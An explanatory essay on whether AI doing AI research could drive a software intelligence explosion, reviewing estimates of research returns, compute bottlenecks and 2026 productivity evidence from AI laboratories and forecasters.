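Suppose research effort grows 50% a year and efficiency triples each year. Then *r* = log 3 ÷ log 1.5 = 2.7, and each doubling of total effort to date multiplies efficiency by about 6.5. If growth in effort falls to 10% a year, efficiency growth slows towards 1.1^2.7 = 1.3x a year. It slows gradually because total effort to date still grows faster than 10% a year for a while. Efficiency would grow 2.6x in the first year after the change, 1.6x in the sixth and 1.4x in the eleventh. If effort stopped growing, the yearly growth factor would keep falling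 towards 1.

For Moore's law, the same formula gives an *r* of about 5, because transistor density grew 1.41x a year while research effort grew only 1.07x. So research productivity can fall steeply even when *r* is well above 1.

Economists often use a more general equation, which Whitfill and colleagues apply to AI:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is software efficiency and *E* is research effort. A larger β means each further percentage gain is harder to find. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles progress, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. Under steady growth, *r* = λ/β.

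This model simplifies in three ways. It attributes all software progress to research effort, including gains that came from making training runs larger. It doesn't define effort, which could mean people, experiments or both. It keeps *r* constant, although *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best performance possible on a given amount of hardware.

### When AI does the research

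Human research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire, but better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a model in which AI systems do all the research and the hardware never changes.

Suppose a set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers finish the second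 in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster still.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. The table applies this formula, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to become 32x as efficient | Months until growth becomes infinite |
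|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 | never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 | never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 | never |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, the boost fades. The infinite growth in the equation would not happen in practice, because *r* would fall as software approached physical limits. Forethought sees no reason to think the first AI systems able to do all AI research would already be close to those limits, but nobody has measured how far away the limits are.

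Even if the boost from automation fades, it could be large. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model can then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Forethought also guesses that full automation might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. With *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first year, before progress slowed.

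*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that growth in total research effort should jump once AI does a substantial share of the work. It estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the work done by humans. For example, suppose AI does 1% of the research and its contribution grows 25x a year, while human effort grows 4% a year. Total effort grows 1.3x in the first year and 5.7x in the second. The example assumes that AI can replace human work on every task, which is the disputed point.

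If humans still have to do part of the work, even unlimited AI labour has a limited effect. Tadepalli derives the ceiling:

maximum research capacity = *L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

*L* is the amount of human research labour, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another, and the formula applies when it is below 1. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, research capacity can reach at most 100 times what humans could achieve alone. If σ is close to zero, the ceiling is 10 times. Automating 99% of the tasks raises these ceilings to 10,000 and 100 times. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, and a high share of automated work is not enough to predict a feedback loop.

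### Estimates of *r*

Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them calculated by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, and its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. It measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It divides a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees.

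Forethought then adjusts for gains that these estimates leave out. Post-training and faster inference might raise *r* by up to 2x, and new capabilities perhaps by another 2x, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the historical data come from periods when computing power was growing, and progress on fixed hardware would probably be harder, so Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2. These adjustments are judgements, as large as the differences they are meant to settle. The final range is consistent with both a fading boost and rapid acceleration.

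Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI proposes two corrections to earlier estimates of *r* for language models. Those estimates were based on software improving 3x a year, but Ho thinks the rate is closer to 10x, which would raise *r*. They also include gains that were attributed to researchers but came from scaling up training compute, and removing those gains would lower *r*.

The formula for *r* shows how large the corrections could be. The table combines three rates of growth in research effort with Ho's 10x, the older 3x, and the 1.6x a year that experiments on small models suggest when compute stays fixed.

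| Yearly software progress | Effort grows 1.5x | Effort grows 2x | Effort grows 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3x | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10x | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Ho expects his first correction to raise *r* several-fold, but by this formula, going from 3x to 10x raises it only 2.1-fold. Going from 3x to 1.6x more than halves it, so the two corrections are similar in size. Growth in research effort matters just as much and is also uncertain. One estimate is that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, while others put staff growth at frontier laboratories at 2x to 3x. Total staff is a poor measure of research effort because it includes people in sales and other departments.

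Ho concluded that a software explosion was less likely than he had thought, mainly because he expects compute shortages to be a strong constraint. He still puts the chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient within a year at about 15%. Better data could also drive a feedback loop that relies less on larger training runs, for example if AI systems built better practice environments for their successors.

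Progress could still accelerate even though past gains depended on scale. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may bring new algorithms within reach. If so, automated researchers who started work after a large increase could find many improvements that do nothing at today's scale. No experiment has tested algorithms at those larger scales.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

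The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research labour can replace experiments. Suppose labour accounts for two thirds of research spending and experiments for one third, and AI increases research labour 100-fold while compute for experiments stays fixed. If labour can fully replace experiments, research output rises 67-fold. If the elasticity is 1, output rises 100^(2/3) = 22-fold. If the elasticity is zero, output doesn't rise at all, because each idea needs a fixed amount of compute.

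Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of compute and labour at AI companies. Their baseline model implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Their alternative model, which accounts for experiments near the size of frontier models needing more compute as those models grow, gives an elasticity of about zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need such large experiments. The data are also limited, particularly on wages and research compute, and Whitfill and Wu suggest randomised trials as a better method.

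Forethought gives several reasons why automated researchers might manage with the chips they have:

- More efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more experiments of a given capability.
- Small experiments can predict large results. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- Abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more promising ideas and stop a run once the answer is clear.
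- Work on prompts and on the software around a model needs little compute.

The most convincing of these is that experiments would need less compute, because that would follow automatically from the progress the feedback loop produces. But this helps only if experiments at a fixed level of capability stay informative. If a new idea has to work at the full size of the next model, hardware still limits the number of useful tests. The success with GPT-4 was in predicting how a known method behaves at a larger size, which is easier than judging a new method. OpenAI staff have also described ideas that worked in small models and failed in large ones.

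Training time is another constraint, since a new model takes months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30x gain could make a run three times shorter and still leave a 10x gain in effective compute. Using gains this way would delay acceleration but not prevent it, if developers accepted a smaller improvement in each new model.

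### Forecasts tied to compute

Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the constraint, and forecast that halving its growth rate would halve the growth rate of time horizons. In their main model, *E* in the equation for software progress stands for experimental compute only, not labour.

The four-year delay in reaching a one-month time horizon, from 2029 to 2033, applies if a model must succeed at tasks half the time. If it must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after growth in compute slows.

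When Whitfill and colleagues allow for the slight levelling-off of time horizons at high compute, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven. The evidence for the levelling-off is weak because it comes from only two families of models.

The researchers state that their main model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, using estimates that labour accounts for 67% of research input at OpenAI and that *r* is 0.95. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. This small difference assumes that research staff keep growing 1.6x a year, but AI could make research labour grow much faster.

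The same equation allows a rough test of what would happen then. On fixed hardware, software efficiency grows in proportion to labour raised to the power 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64. If AI made research labour grow 10x in a year, efficiency would grow 10^0.64 = 4.3x, ignoring delays. The same chips could then run about 4.3 times as many AI researchers, who would produce a further gain of 2.5x, and then 1.8x, so the boost would be large but would fade. For progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, *r* has to exceed 1/0.67 = 1.5, instead of the usual threshold of 1, because labour is only 67% of research input.

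The same equation gives an acceleration if labour can replace compute more easily, or if *r* is closer to 3. The forecast is therefore best read as what will happen if AI doesn't greatly increase useful research effort, not as evidence on whether it will.

### Evidence from 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback loop was already strong enough to sustain acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

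returns to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

They assume that software efficiency and research effort both grow 3x a year, which puts the returns to research at 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), where a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. With these values, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

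The paper estimates the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about 4x as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineers was still doubtful. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about 12x. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

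The result depends heavily on the assumed returns to research. If software improves 10x a year, as Ho believes, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. If software improves only 1.6x a year at constant compute, the threshold is about 36%. The 4x gain is very probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Even a 2x gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below the 7% threshold from Ho's rate. Total research output also rises by less than engineering productivity, because research needs compute as well as labour. The conclusion that the loop was too weak in mid-2026 is more likely right than wrong, but the margin is uncertain.

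Most of the available measurements come from the companies themselves:

| Measure, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Result | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain reported by technical workers | 1.4–2x | METR survey |
| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic staff | about 4x | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8x | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which the best Claude model beat human researchers | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
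| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models, over six months | 100x | OpenAI |

None of these directly measures the pace of progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. The 100-fold rise shows that OpenAI found AI coding worth paying for, but the starting share may have been tiny, and the rise measures an input to research rather than its results. People are also poor judges of their own productivity with AI. A 2025 study of experienced software developers found that AI tools made them slower, even though they believed the tools had made them faster.

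Anthropic tried to measure AI's role more directly with an automation index published in September 2026. By Anthropic's account, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with humans supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also found no sustained twofold speed-up. Both findings can be true because AI may take over the easier work first, while the remaining tasks still limit the overall speed.

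OpenAI said the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Such results would be hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop, though one company's tasks may not cover the work where AI helps most.

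Even a real acceleration could be brief. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity. AI can improve it quickly because a computer can check the result, but the gain can't exceed a factor of two. Progress can also stall when AI improves only one part of a process. If two steps each use half the compute and AI eliminates nearly all the compute used by one, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, and think acceleration is more likely in easily checked fields such as programming and mathematics than across all useful work.

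In a slower feedback loop, better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. This loop can relieve a shortage of compute that would stop software-only growth, but its speed depends on how quickly companies can raise money and build data centres. Local opposition is one obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

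In a METR survey published in August 2025, experts put the median probability of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029 at 20%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it at 8%. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what Cunningham and colleagues ask for: how fast software efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.
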